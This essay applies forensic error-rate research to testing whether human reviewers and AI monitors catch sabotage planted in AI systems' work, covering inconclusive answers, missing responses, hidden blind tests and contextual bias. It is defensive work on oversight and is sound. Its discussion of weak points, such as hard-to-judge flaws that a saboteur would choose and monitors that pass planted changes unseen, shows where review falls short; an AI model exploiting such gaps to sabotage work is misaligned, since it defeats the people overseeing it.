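Forensic researchers have argued for years about how to score inconclusive answers. Monson and colleagues hold that they are not errors, because an answer that makes no claim about the source can't be wrong about it. Some bullets carry too few marks for anyone to decide, for instance because of damage or corrosion, and an honest examiner should then decline to guess. Inconclusive answers also protect suspects from bad identifications. The 2011 fingerprint data partly support this view. On 38% of the same-finger pairs, no examiner reached a conclusion, probably because the prints were too poor to judge.

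The opposing argument is that "inconclusive" lets examiners avoid difficult items and still look accurate. One participant in the 2011 study made no wrong exclusions, but identified only 16% of the same-finger pairs and excluded only 5% of the different-finger pairs they judged usable. An error rate of zero is misleading for someone who so rarely reached a conclusion. Examiners also disagree about which items are too hard. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) points out that when one examiner in the palm-print study answered "inconclusive", another reached a decision on the same pair 61% of the time.

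Some critics treat inconclusive answers as potential errors, while others would leave them out of the calculation. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, takes the second position on a handwriting study. Examiners in that study wrongly attributed two samples to one writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Leaving out the inconclusive answers reduces the total to 3,166 decisions and raises the rate to 3.6%. Kukucka argues that keeping inconclusives in the denominator in effect counts them as correct. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) respond in *Reply to Kukucka* that they don't count inconclusives as correct when they calculate how often examiners were right, and that they published several versions of the rate.

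Both calculations are legitimate, but they measure different things. A defendant facing a declared match wants to know how often definite answers are wrong, while a laboratory manager may care more about the share of all comparisons that end in a wrong answer.

Luby and Kadane suggest looking at where the inconclusive answers fall. Imagine eight examiners who each judge the same four items, with a quarter of all answers inconclusive. If two examiners answer "inconclusive" to everything and the other six never do, the cause is the examiners. If all eight are unsure about the same item and decide on the other three, the cause is the item. To measure this in real data, Luby and Kadane calculate each examiner's share of inconclusive answers and the variance of those shares, and then do the same for the items. The examiners' part is

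r = examiner variance ÷ (examiner variance + item variance)

For same-finger pairs in the 2011 study, r was about 0.07, so nearly all the variation came from the prints. For bullets from the same gun, r was about 0.53, but it fell to 0.37 for most examiners when Luby and Kadane accounted for examiners having seen different items. In both studies, they also counted "no value" or "unsuitable" answers as inconclusive. Firearms examiners seem to differ more in their willingness to decide than fingerprint examiners, or else the bullets differed less in difficulty than the fingerprints.

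The same calculation would help a laboratory decide whom to train, provided several reviewers judge each case. The laboratory should not use it to excuse any misses. If all reviewers are unsure about the same planted flaw, r attributes their uncertainty to the case rather than to them, but a saboteur would want to use that kind of flaw.

### What "not sure" should count as

For reviewers of AI work, the answer depends on what the laboratory does when a reviewer is unsure. Suppose they judge 40 planted cases and 60 honest controls:

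| Answer | Planted cases | Honest controls |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | 24 | 6 |
| Clear | 6 | 42 |
| Not sure | 10 | 12 |

Many organisations let work go ahead unless somebody objects. Under that rule, the ten sabotaged projects that reviewers were unsure about get through, so they count as misses along with the six that reviewers cleared. If the laboratory instead holds uncertain work for a further check, those ten projects have not got through yet, but the 12 unsure answers on honest controls cause delays and count as false alarms.

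| Treatment of "not sure" | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The work goes ahead | 16 ÷ 40 = 40% | 6 ÷ 60 = 10% |
| The laboratory holds the work | 6 ÷ 40 = 15% | 18 ÷ 60 = 30% |
| The testers drop the answer | 6 ÷ 30 = 20% | 6 ÷ 48 = 12.5% |
| Never an error, as in most black-box studies | 6 ÷ 40 = 15% | 6 ÷ 60 = 10% |

The last row combines the lower miss rate with the lower false-alarm rate. No laboratory could achieve both, because it would already have to know which uncertain work was sabotaged in order to stop only that work. The forensic convention makes more sense in a courtroom, where an inconclusive comparison adds nothing to the case. AI work has no such neutral outcome, because somebody will either use it or not.

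Under approval by default, "not sure" on a planted case is a miss. So is a case that the reviewer abandoned when time ran out, if the real process would have let it through. The miss rate measures how much sabotage gets past review. It doesn't have to grade individual reviewers, so counting honest doubt as a miss is less harsh than it may seem. A high share of unsure answers on planted cases is also useful to know about, because holding uncertain work could then lower the miss rate. In the example, this rule would cut the miss rate from 40% to 15% without any improvement in the reviewers' skill, but it would also delay 12 more honest projects.

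A suspicion score from 0 to 100 doesn't remove the problem. Undecided reviewers tend to write 50, so the choice between a threshold of 50 and 51 determines how their cases are counted, without anyone noticing. The laboratory should choose the threshold to match its actual policy for doubtful work.

Recording why a reviewer was unsure also helps. Under the 2022 fingerprint instructions, examiners graded an inconclusive comparison as leaning towards the same source, leaning towards different sources, or neither. If they did reach a conclusion, they reported whether it was borderline. Reviewers of AI output could say whether they found something suspicious but couldn't confirm it, ran out of time, or lacked the expertise to judge. A laboratory can fix a lack of time with longer reviews and a lack of expertise by assigning someone else. These reasons should not change how the testers score the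 case.

Reviewers may also be more willing to say "not sure" in a test they know about than at work. Cuellar notes that firearms examiners answer "inconclusive" far more often in studies than in casework.

### Who takes part

An error rate measured on some examiners may not apply to others who differ from them. The statisticians Khan and Carriquiry report in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) that every black-box study they know of relied on volunteers, who may be more confident or less busy than their colleagues. Most participants in the 2011 study were volunteers, though employers had encouraged or required some to join. The later fingerprint study also recruited publicly, through an open call titled *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023).

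To see whom the firearms study might have left out, Khan and Carriquiry collected the CVs of 60 firearms experts from a legal database. They quote entry criteria that included membership of the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners and a job in an accredited public laboratory. Of the 60 experts, 63.3% were current members and 65% had a public employer, but only 38.3% met both criteria, so most of these expert witnesses would have been ineligible for the study, which courts use to judge testimony like theirs.

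That figure should be read with caution. Khan and Carriquiry say that their 60 experts are not a representative sample, partly because the database leans towards federal courts. Accounts of the entry criteria also conflict. Monson and colleagues write that they did not require examiners to be members of the association, and that they sought volunteers from every kind of employment except self-employment. Of the 157 participants who answered a question about accreditation, 18 said their laboratory was not accredited. The actual rules may have been looser than the quoted ones, although Monson and colleagues agree that they used a convenience sample.

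The likely direction of the bias matters more than the exact percentage. Accredited laboratories have to test their examiners' proficiency, which probably weeds out some poor performers, so a study that over-represents these laboratories may report a lower error rate than that of the whole profession. This inference is plausible, but nobody has measured how often the excluded examiners err.

An AI laboratory knows who reviews its AI systems' work, so it can test every reviewer or draw names at random, including contractors and people who only review occasionally. Ulery and colleagues could not draw a random sample of American fingerprint examiners because no list of them exists. The laboratory should not accept volunteers, and it should give those it selects working time for the test. It should also record who declined and what kind of work they normally review.

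An outside research group usually can't test a company's own reviewers. It may have to hire whoever answers an advertisement, and should then describe its result as the miss rate of those recruits. The company's real miss rate could be higher if the recruits are better at machine learning than its ordinary reviewers. It could also be lower, since the company's reviewers know its code.

### Answers that never arrive

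Some examiners sign up and then answer nothing, and others answer only part of the test. In the 2011 fingerprint study, about a third of those who enrolled were not in the results, but the rest answered almost everything. Khan and Carriquiry estimate that around a third of those who showed interest in the firearms study never took part, and that participants left about 35% of the bullet comparisons unanswered across all stages. Examiners in the 2022 fingerprint study left about 9% of their assigned comparisons unanswered, even though the software did not allow skipping.

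Missing answers do little harm to the estimate if they are missing by chance, but more if people skip the items they would have got wrong. An examiner who says "I was too busy" may still have skipped those items, because someone short of time might do the easy comparisons and leave the hard ones.

The palm-print study contains some weak evidence of this. Examiners working outside the United States were 18% of the participants but made half of the false matches. They were also somewhat more likely to leave more than half of their items blank. Khan and Carriquiry calculated a 4.9% probability that a difference at least that large would arise by chance. They found a similar link for unaccredited laboratories, but none for two other traits associated with errors.

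In their 2023 paper, Khan and Carriquiry tried to estimate how the missing answers might affect the error rate. They used the palm-print study's different-source comparisons, 22 assigned to each of 226 active examiners, or 4,972 in all. Examiners had reached a decision, including "inconclusive", on only 2,560 of them. Twelve of these decisions were false matches, and the study's published error rate was 0.4%.

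The model gives each examiner three probabilities: of making an error on an item, of answering an item they would get right, and of answering an item they would get wrong. In the model, each probability varies between examiners according to a beta distribution, and an examiner's errors on different items are independent. The model doesn't account for item difficulty or examiner training, and it treats an answer of "no value" as missing.

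The result depends on what the model assumes about the missing answers:

| Assumption about missing answers | Inconclusives count as correct | Inconclusives count as missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to whether the examiner would have erred | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Related to whether the examiner would have erred | 8.4% | 28.4% |

The second row is so much higher because, with inconclusives counted as correct, the fitted response rates are about 60% for items examiners would get right and only about 1% for items they would get wrong. At those rates, roughly 400 of the 2,412 missing answers would have been false matches, or about one in six, compared with one in 213 of the submitted answers. To skip so selectively, examiners would have to be unusually good at recognizing which items they would get wrong.

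Khan and Carriquiry believe, but cannot demonstrate, that information about the items and examiners would lower the estimates, and they say the results would still not be the true error rate. They offer the model as a way to explore how much the missing answers could matter. The 8.4% and 28.4% are therefore best read as warnings about gaps in the data. Both figures concern false matches in one palm-print study, not misses or firearms.

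They made a similar point about firearms with a simulation in their earlier paper. The simulated examiners left about 18% of comparisons blank and tended to skip the ones they would have got wrong. The answers they gave had the same false positive rate as the real study, 0.7%, but the rate across all assigned items was 3.6%. Data the FBI team released later did not fit this scenario, because everyone who made a false match had answered all their items.

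For a sabotage test, simple limits on the miss rate are easier to defend than a model of the missing answers. Suppose 20 reviewers receive 12 planted cases each and return answers on 200 of the 240, missing 50. The miss rate on the returned cases is 25%. Counting all 40 unanswered cases as caught lowers the rate to 50 ÷ 240, or about 21%, while counting them all as missed raises it to 90 ÷ 240, or 37.5%. The testers can report 25% with a range from 21% to 37.5% without guessing why anyone skipped a case. In the palm-print study, which had nearly 2,500 missing answers, the same method gives a range from 0.2% to 49%, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

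A better remedy is to reduce the number of unanswered cases by making tests shorter and reserving time for them during the working day. The testers should also keep a record of every case they assigned, including the unanswered ones, and release it with the names removed. Khan and Carriquiry asked for such records from the palm-print study, but the researchers declined, so nobody outside the team can check whether the skipped prints were the hard ones.

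## Tests hidden in ordinary work

Reviewers who know they are being tested may catch more sabotage than they would in ordinary work, even if the laboratory picks them at random, gives them enough time and collects every answer. Someone told that some of 36 projects contain planted flaws will look for flaws, but may skim a similar project on a normal working day. A blind test presents the planted case as ordinary work, so it measures how reviewers perform when they have no particular reason to try harder.

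### Why people do better when they know

A crime laboratory in Houston began hiding tests in its casework in 2015. Its policy already required analysts to handle declared tests like any other case, but its quality director, Lori Wilson, acknowledged that people who know about a test are likely to be "hypersensitive" (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015).

When the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) tested medical laboratories with both declared samples and samples disguised as routine ones, most laboratories had perfect scores on the declared samples but scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the disguised ones. For the declared samples, laboratories had chosen their most experienced staff, repeated the analysis or asked another laboratory for a second result. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes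 a national study from 1977 in which both false negatives and false positives were more frequent on disguised samples. In 1985, Hansen, Caudill and Boone of the CDC reported on 13 drug-testing laboratories that had received disguised samples through methadone clinics, and concluded that laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests.

Hospital staff also behave differently when they know they are being watched. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* compares staff observed openly with staff observed in secret. Compliance with hand-washing rules was 24 percentage points higher under open observation, and earlier studies had found gaps of 7 to 34 points. The gap varied with occupation and location, so no standard correction could turn a result from open observation into a realistic one.

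Researchers often call this the Hawthorne effect, after studies in the 1920s and 1930s at a Western Electric factory where brighter and dimmer lighting both supposedly raised output. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* calls the term ambiguous and notes harsh criticism of the original studies. The studies in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* cover groups as different as schoolchildren who filled in yearly questionnaires and family doctors who reviewed their cases with researchers. The label is therefore little help in predicting how any particular group will behave.

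Reviewers of AI work would probably search harder if they knew they were being tested, so the test would understate their miss rate and might overstate their false-alarm rate. This is an inference from other fields, and a laboratory should check it on its own reviewers.

### The Dutch programme

*Design and results of an exploratory double blind testing program* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, 2015) describes ten mock cases that outside parties sent to the Netherlands Forensic Institute as if they were real, starting in 2010. Examiners drew 29 conclusions about bullets and cartridge cases, and none contradicted the truth. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a larger programme that followed in 2015 and 2016. It was "part-declared" in that examiners knew tests would come, but not when or from whom. The researchers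 had also announced the programme in a journal, so they could not quietly drop an embarrassing result.

A member of the national police fired 137 cartridges from 40 pistols, corroded or damaged some of the cartridge cases to make them look like street evidence, and divided the cartridge cases into 21 mock cases. The examiners had to decide how many guns had fired each set and which cartridge cases came from the same gun. All 53 of their conclusions were right. Because the sample was small, Kerkhoff and colleagues calculate that the true error rate could still be as high as 6.8%.

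They also measured whether the disguise worked. After every case, real or mock, examiners recorded on a questionnaire whether they thought the case had been a test.

| What the examiner believed | 21 tests | 779 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| It was a test | 3 | 8 |
| It was a real case | 7 | 382 |
| Didn't know | 10 | 380 |
| No valid answer | 1 | 9 |

The seven tests that examiners mistook for real cases had all supposedly come from Caribbean islands with ties to the Netherlands. St. Maarten pays for the institute's services, so the testers had prepared a signed invoice for it. The three tests that examiners recognised each contained cartridge cases from several guns of the same type. This mix is rare in real casework, but testers need it because an examiner can only make a false match if the evidence comes from different guns. People who design tests for reviewers of AI work face a similar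 conflict, because a small project with one clear conclusion is easy to score but may look nothing like what reviewers usually receive.

### How the Houston laboratory hides its tests

The Houston programme is much larger and runs continuously. It started with blood samples in September 2015 and later expanded to firearms, drugs, fingerprints, DNA and digital evidence. Hundl and colleagues describe the procedure in enough detail for others to copy it.

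The laboratory's Quality Division runs the programme. Its staff report directly to executive management and do not examine evidence. For each mock case, they use a fake-name website to invent a suspect, choose an address in Houston and obtain a real police case number. A vendor supplies blood with a known alcohol content, the police hand over drugs and guns they had planned to destroy, and staff volunteers leave fingerprints under false names. Managers in the firearms section fire the test bullets.

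Staff then take the evidence to the police property room, where it gets the same kind of barcode as other evidence. They request the analysis in the name of a police officer who has agreed to this, and they tell the officer about the case in case an analyst calls with a question. Since 2017, the laboratory's software has been able to hide which cases are tests from everyone outside the Quality Division. Some supervisors still know, because they have to keep similar tests away from analysts who sit together.

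When the report comes back, the Quality Division compares it with the expected result. For a blood sample, the reported alcohol level must agree with the vendor's figure within the measurement's uncertainty. Other sections have their own criteria. By 2018, the target was for hidden tests to equal 5% of each section's monthly casework, or about 30 drug cases but only one firearms case.

From September 2015 to the end of 2018, the Quality Division submitted 973 test cases. Analysts completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and recognised 51 as tests. They recognised 31 of 284 drug cases, 3 of 25 firearms cases and 1 of 107 fingerprint comparisons. The true numbers may be higher, since analysts can recognise a test without reporting it. To encourage reports, the laboratory gives a gift card for each correct guess and charges a dollar for each wrong one. Analysts must explain their reasoning,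 which the Quality Division uses to improve later test cases.

Few of the clues had anything to do with the science. The handwriting on some forms was too neat to be a police officer's, so the testers began writing with their other hand. Several blood kits had consecutive case numbers. Two neighbouring drug analysts noticed that their results were almost identical. One analyst received a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it, and another saw the Quality Division's name in the record of who had handled the evidence. An examiner thought that a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly called the case a test, although she had never examined that gun.

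Mistakes still occurred despite the perfect score of 901. In one drug case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint work, and their analysis made that work impossible. The laboratory added another check. In a different case, an analyst correctly reported methamphetamine in a sample that the answer key listed as pure cocaine. The testers had contaminated the sample while preparing it.

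### Firearms results and the effect of recognising a test

Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on the 51 firearms cases that examiners completed between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners never matched evidence from different guns and never separated evidence from the same gun. The laboratory recorded no unsatisfactory results, but examiners answered "inconclusive" in 225 of 558 comparisons, or 40.3%, when a definite answer was true. Those 558 include 29 judgements on fragments and other pieces that were unfit for comparison. Without them, the share is 42.5%, and it varies widely with the evidence:

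| True answer | Evidence | Comparisons | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | Bullets | 192 | 109 (57%) |
| Same gun | Cartridge cases | 194 | 10 (5%) |
| Different guns | Bullets | 72 | 59 (82%) |
| Different guns | Cartridge cases | 71 | 47 (66%) |

The laboratory counts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if it is technically sound. In a review of AI work, this rule would hide misses. Managers in the firearms section evaluate the evidence beforehand and review the results afterward, so the scoring isn't fully independent. Two examiners agree on each answer, and one bullet can appear in several comparisons. The figures therefore describe how the section as a whole handles deliberately difficult evidence and can't be read as individual error rates.

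Nicholas Scurich, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, later worked with the Houston laboratory on *The Hawthorne effect in studies of firearm and toolmark examiners* (2025), which compares the tests that examiners recognised with those they didn't. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports that examiners who realised a case was a test were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive". Scurich calls this "direct proof" that examiners behave differently in tests. Itiel Dror, a cognitive neuroscientist, wrote that the Houston data refute all black-box studies "as they have been conducted to date".

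Other researchers dispute the finding. Max Guyll, a psychologist at Arizona State University, told Undark that several problems with the data prevent firm conclusions. Todd Weller, a forensic scientist, said that setting one laboratory's tests against national studies was "comparing apples to oranges". The editor said the journal had opened an investigation after receiving concerns about the paper.

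The result is plausible but weakly supported, because only three of 11 examiners recognised any tests, and the tests they recognised were not a random sample. They spotted some because the evidence looked too clean or came from a gun in the laboratory's own collection. If such evidence was also harder or easier to judge, that could explain part of the difference.

Comparisons between tests and everyday work have a similar weakness. In a 2022 survey by Scurich and colleagues, firearms examiners estimated that about 20% of their answers in casework were inconclusive. The share exceeded 50% in some declared studies, and *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* reports a commercial declared test in which it was almost half. But the share was also around 40% in Houston's hidden tests, which suggests that difficult evidence accounts for much of the gap.

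A laboratory could get a clearer answer by sending similar cases both as declared tests and disguised as ordinary work. Davis, Hawks and Blanke (1988) describe a pilot of this kind in *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing*. Fifty commercial laboratories received urine with and without added drugs, in both forms. With AI work, the same planted case can go to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers, only one of which knows that it is a test. Any difference between their miss rates beyond chance would then come from that knowledge.

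### Testing the person or the whole process

Houston's fingerprint tests show that a hidden test can measure something other than human judgement, in this case the database search. The laboratory submitted 376 prints in 144 mock cases. Examiners made no false positive errors, and they made only two false negative errors when the search returned the right person. But they reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the source was in the database.

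Most of this gap comes from the search tool. If the right person isn't on the list of candidates it returns, the examiner has nobody to identify. Houston's scoring rules count "no match" as satisfactory in that case. This is fair to the examiner, but a miss by the software sets back a burglary investigation as much as a miss by the examiner.

The same thing can happen wherever an AI monitor decides which work people see. Suppose a laboratory feeds 100 planted changes into the start of its process. The monitor sends 60 of them to human reviewers and lets the other 40 through. The reviewers catch 45 of the 60. Their miss rate is 15 ÷ 60, or 25%, while the miss rate of the whole process is 55 ÷ 100, or 55%. Training the reviewers could at best reduce the miss rate of the whole process to 40%.

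Testers can assess both the monitor and the human reviewer by inserting a planted case at the start of the process and recording what happens at each stage. A case inserted after the monitor tests only the reviewer. A developer needs the miss rate for the whole process to decide whether to rely on its safeguards, and the miss rate for each stage to know what to fix.

### Keeping planted flaws out of use

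The Houston testers plan how to contain a mock case before they make it. To keep false identities out of state and federal files, they present fingerprint cases as burglaries and other non-violent crimes, whose prints the laboratory searches only in the local database. They also package mock cartridge cases as if the police had entered them in the national ballistics database, but do not enter them.

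A planted flaw in software needs a similar barrier. The testers can build the flawed change in an isolated copy of the project and register it with an automatic block that reviewers can't see. If a reviewer approves the change, the reviewer sees the usual confirmation, but the block keeps the change out of the real code. The honest version goes in instead, so colleagues waiting for the work aren't delayed. The barrier must be in place as soon as the testers create the flaw, because other AI agents may read or copy code before anyone approves it. The testers should also keep the flawed version out of any data used to train models.

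Research findings are harder to contain. A reviewer who approves a report might mention its conclusion to a colleague, and no software can block that. Hidden research cases should therefore concern minor questions that no decision depends on, and the testers should tell the reviewer that the case was a test within a day or so. This excludes the most important safety results, for which a declared test is better.

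The test also needs a plan for when a reviewer catches a planted case. A report of suspected sabotage should alarm people, and it might lead a company to shut down an AI system or call in its security team. Someone on duty in that team needs the list of planted cases so that they can stop the response, but only after the reviewer has filed the report.

### Keeping the secret and paying for it

Like neat handwriting, details of AI work can reveal a test. A reviewer may become suspicious if nobody remembers requesting the project, its files all date from the same minute, or the agent's log is missing. Unlike a bullet in a firearms test, the AI agent that supposedly did the work can also be questioned, so its log and answers must fit the flawed version. A project lead can agree to be named as the requester, as police officers do in Houston.

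Some reviewers will recognise a test however well it is disguised. Testers can easily copy the Dutch questionnaire, as long as reviewers answer it after every piece of work. They should then report the miss rate with and without the recognised cases. Kerkhoff and colleagues did this, giving their result both for all 53 conclusions and for the 39 left after removing the recognised tests.

Testers also need to hide honest controls among the reviewer's ordinary work. They can't rely on the rest of that work as a control because nobody knows whether it is honest. Controls that the testers have checked in advance carry little risk and don't need the same containment as the sabotaged samples.

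Labour matters more than the cost of materials. In 2018, the Houston laboratory spent $28,901 on supplies for its toxicology tests and nothing on supplies for its firearms tests, because it made the firearms evidence itself. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time staff. If a team of AI reviewers completes 2,000 reviews a year, adding hidden tests equal to 5% of that number would mean 100 more reviews. At 90 minutes each, the time Shenoy and colleagues allowed, these would take 150 hours. Making and checking the planted cases would probably take much longer.

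### Consent and the Linux dispute

Both forensic laboratories told their staff to expect hidden tests. US law on research with human subjects required Monson and colleagues to tell participants about their study. A company that checks the quality of its own employees' work is in a different position, but if it also wants to publish the results as research, it should get an ethics review first.

Unannounced tests can go badly. One led to a dispute in 2021 over Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent some Linux maintainers deliberately flawed changes under false names to see whether they would notice. The maintainers had not agreed to take part. The researchers said they had made sure none of these changes entered the code, and the university's ethics board had decided that the project was not research on human subjects.

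In April 2021, after more questionable changes arrived from the university, a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, banned its contributions. Maintainers then rechecked hundreds of the university's earlier changes. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

The researchers collected decisions by identifiable people, some of them volunteers, who lost working time to an experiment they had never heard of. This makes it unconvincing to defend the experiment as a study of a process, not individuals. The researchers could have asked the project's leaders for permission, and the leaders could have told maintainers that tests might arrive at some point during the year. The objection that a warning would have changed the behaviour being measured is also unconvincing, because the Dutch examiners had a similar warning and still recognised only three tests in 21. Containing the flaws did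 not prevent the loss of trust, which led to far more work than the test itself.

An AI company should therefore limit hidden tests to its own reviewers and to contractors who have agreed to them in writing. It should not send planted flaws to outside projects that haven't given permission. Before the programme starts, the company should tell reviewers that they will be tested, who will see their results and what it will do with those results. It doesn't need to tell them when a test will come or how many to expect.

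### What happens to reviewers who miss

Houston's managers promised analysts that the laboratory would treat a failed test like any other quality problem, under its existing rules. Analysts largely accepted the programme, and the gift cards made it something of a game.

The results of Shenoy and colleagues suggest that people who review AI work will fail far more often than Houston's analysts, so the rules matter more. After a miss, the testers should show the reviewer the flaw privately and ask what happened. The reviewer may have had too little time or been given work outside their field, and both are problems for a manager to solve. A single miss is weak evidence of a reviewer's ability and shouldn't affect their pay. Someone who repeatedly misses flaws that colleagues catch may need training or different work.

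Some people argue for penalties because they make reviewers more careful. Hundl and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that blind testing can cut error rates by as much as 46%, depending partly on the penalties people face. But if a company punishes misses and ignores false alarms, reviewers can protect themselves by flagging everything. Punishment also gives them a reason to warn each other about tests.

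### Objections to hidden tests

Before the Houston programme, some practitioners thought it practically impossible to keep examiners from noticing a test. The programme showed that a large laboratory can do it with its own quality staff and a helpful police department. A small company might struggle to do the same. Software tests do have one advantage, because testers can copy a project perfectly, whereas two bullets from the same gun are never quite identical.

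Reviewers know that any case might be a hidden test, so one could object that the tests aren't really blind. This knowledge may make reviewers more careful, but it affects their real work equally, so the measured miss rate applies to that work as long as the programme continues. The rate may no longer apply if the company runs hidden tests for three months, publishes the result and then ends the programme.

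The small number of tests is a more serious limit. The Houston firearms section needed five and a half years to complete 51 cases. Peter Stout, the laboratory's head, considers that too narrow a basis for conclusions about firearms examiners in the United States, of whom he estimates there are roughly 900. A company can use declared tests to cover many kinds of flaw and a smaller set of hidden tests to learn how much better its reviewers do when they know they are being tested.

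Hidden tests could also lead a reviewer who finds real sabotage to assume that the testers planted it and feel no urgency. This risk matters more for sabotage than for bullets. Examiners in the Dutch programme suspected 11 cases of being tests, but eight were real cases. Houston's gift cards might make this mistake more likely by rewarding people for spotting tests. Reviewers of AI work should therefore have to file their verdict before they can guess whether the case was a test, and the security team should treat every report of sabotage as real until the person with the list has checked it.

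## What reviewers are told before they look

Work usually reaches a reviewer with a summary, a list of passed tests, and perhaps a colleague's approval and a score from an automated monitor. The reviewer may read all of these before opening the code, so the miss rate in any test may depend on them, whether or not reviewers know they are being tested. Forensic scientists call it contextual bias when irrelevant information shifts an expert's judgement of the evidence.

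### Which information bears on the evidence

Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, gives a formal test for telling useful context from the biasing kind. A fingerprint examiner weighs the evidence E, meaning the two patterns, under two hypotheses: H, that the prints come from the same finger, and A, that they come from different fingers. A piece of context C bears on the task if it changes the probability of seeing that evidence under at least one of them:

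p(E | H, C) ≠ p(E | H) or p(E | A, C) ≠ p(E | A)

A fingerprint examiner needs to know if a print came from a curved surface, because the curve distorts the print. A confession makes it more likely that the suspect left the print, but it is irrelevant to the comparison because it doesn't change how similar two prints from the same finger look.

For AI work, H is "someone planted a flaw" and E is the code, data and logs. A known logging failure is relevant because it explains a gap in the record that might otherwise look suspicious. An earlier reviewer's approval is irrelevant because it doesn't change the code.

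Thompson accepts that an examiner who takes a confession into account may be right more often, since a confession is good evidence of guilt. But the court may do worse, because jurors then count the confession twice, once directly and once through the fingerprint. The same can happen in an AI laboratory. Suppose a manager treats a monitor's low suspicion score and a reviewer's clearance as two independent reasons to use the work. If the reviewer cleared it partly because the score was low, the manager has much less evidence than it seems.

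A small drop in the evidence people require can make their conclusions much less informative. Thompson fitted a model to the 2011 fingerprint study and found that a declared match was about 500 times as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different fingers. If examiners lowered their threshold for similarity by about a quarter of a standard deviation, the ratio would fall to about 250. A reviewer who has read a reassuring summary may similarly clear a project on less evidence, which would make the clearance a weaker sign that the project contains no sabotage.

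### Examiners who contradicted themselves

The best-known experiment on contextual bias used the Mayfield case. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) recruited five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience, who agreed to a hidden test at some point in the next 12 months. For each examiner, the researchers found a pair of prints that the same examiner had matched in a real case in 2000. Two other experienced examiners, who knew nothing about the cases, confirmed all five matches.

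A colleague then gave each examiner the old pair, said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid investigation, and asked for a decision. The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background. Only one repeated the original match. Three declared a definite non-match, and one found too little information to decide.

Five examiners are too few to estimate a rate. Dror and colleagues argue that the finding would matter even if a sample ten times larger had produced no further changes, because about 8% of examiners would still have changed their answers. A more serious weakness is that the study had no comparison group. Nobody saw an old pair again without the Madrid story, so some examiners might have changed their answers anyway. Dror, Champod and colleagues (2011), in *Cognitive Issues in Fingerprint Analysis*, later found that examiners who analysed the same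 mark twice were inconsistent even without context. The Madrid story was also an extreme form of context, since few reviewers will be told that the file they are checking is their profession's most famous mistake.

A second experiment did include a control set. *Why Experts Make Errors* (Dror and Charlton, 2006) gave six examiners prints from their own old cases as if they were new. The examiners had originally matched half of the pairs and excluded the rest. Some pairs now came with biasing case information, such as a confession. In 48 trials, the examiners changed six decisions, mostly on difficult prints, and two examiners changed none.

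*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) gives a 17% rate of change for prints that came with misleading information. If half of the trials included such information, there were four changes in 24 trials with it and two in 24 without. Chance could easily produce a difference that small.

Critics also point out that context mainly affects hard comparisons, and that much forensic work is easier. This objection is weaker for sabotage, because a saboteur can choose flaws that are hard to judge.

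### When context makes experts cautious

A larger experiment produced a different result. In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) asked 43 fingerprint specialists and 86 medical students to judge the same six pairs of prints. Sixteen of the specialists first received conclusions they believed came from an internationally known expert, 12 received conclusions supposedly from an ordinary trained examiner, and 15 received none. The students were divided in the same way.

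Context influenced both specialists and students, but it made the specialists more reluctant to declare a match. The specialists who received context made four errors, compared with 46 among the students. There were more students, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. A reviewer who became equally reluctant to flag sabotage would miss more of it.

Other research supports the basic finding. In 2019, Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, published a systematic review of 29 studies. According to a summary on the website of CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre, the studies covered 14 disciplines, and one tested whether clothing found with a skeleton affected judgements of its sex. Among studies of practitioners and trainees, information about the suspect or the crime influenced conclusions in nine of 11. Knowing an earlier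 decision influenced conclusions in all four studies that examined it.

These counts show that the effect is common, but not how many wrong verdicts it causes. Curley, Munro and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing Cognitive Bias in Forensic Decisions* that flawed methods and artificial settings limit how far the experiments' findings apply to casework. They also discuss the view that irrelevant information doesn't always lead to error.

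In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (Curley, Breese and colleagues, 2025), 195 people watched short videos of someone walking along a corridor and then decided whether a face belonged to that person. Before some decisions, they read that a person with exceptional face-recognition skills had or hadn't seen a match. When the statement correctly reported a match, people became more accurate, faster and more confident. Being good at recognising faces didn't protect them from the statement's influence. The participants weren't forensic specialists, but the result fits the expert studies. An earlier opinion helps if it is right but can do harm if it is wrong, as when a colleague has missed the sabotage and approved the work.

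### A machine's suggestion as context

Software can also supply the earlier opinion. Automation bias is people's tendency to trust an automated system too much and check less for themselves. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* describes how this bias leads people to accept wrong suggestions and to overlook problems that the system didn't mention. The second error is the greater danger in sabotage review, because the AI tool that helps the reviewer may also miss a subtle flaw.

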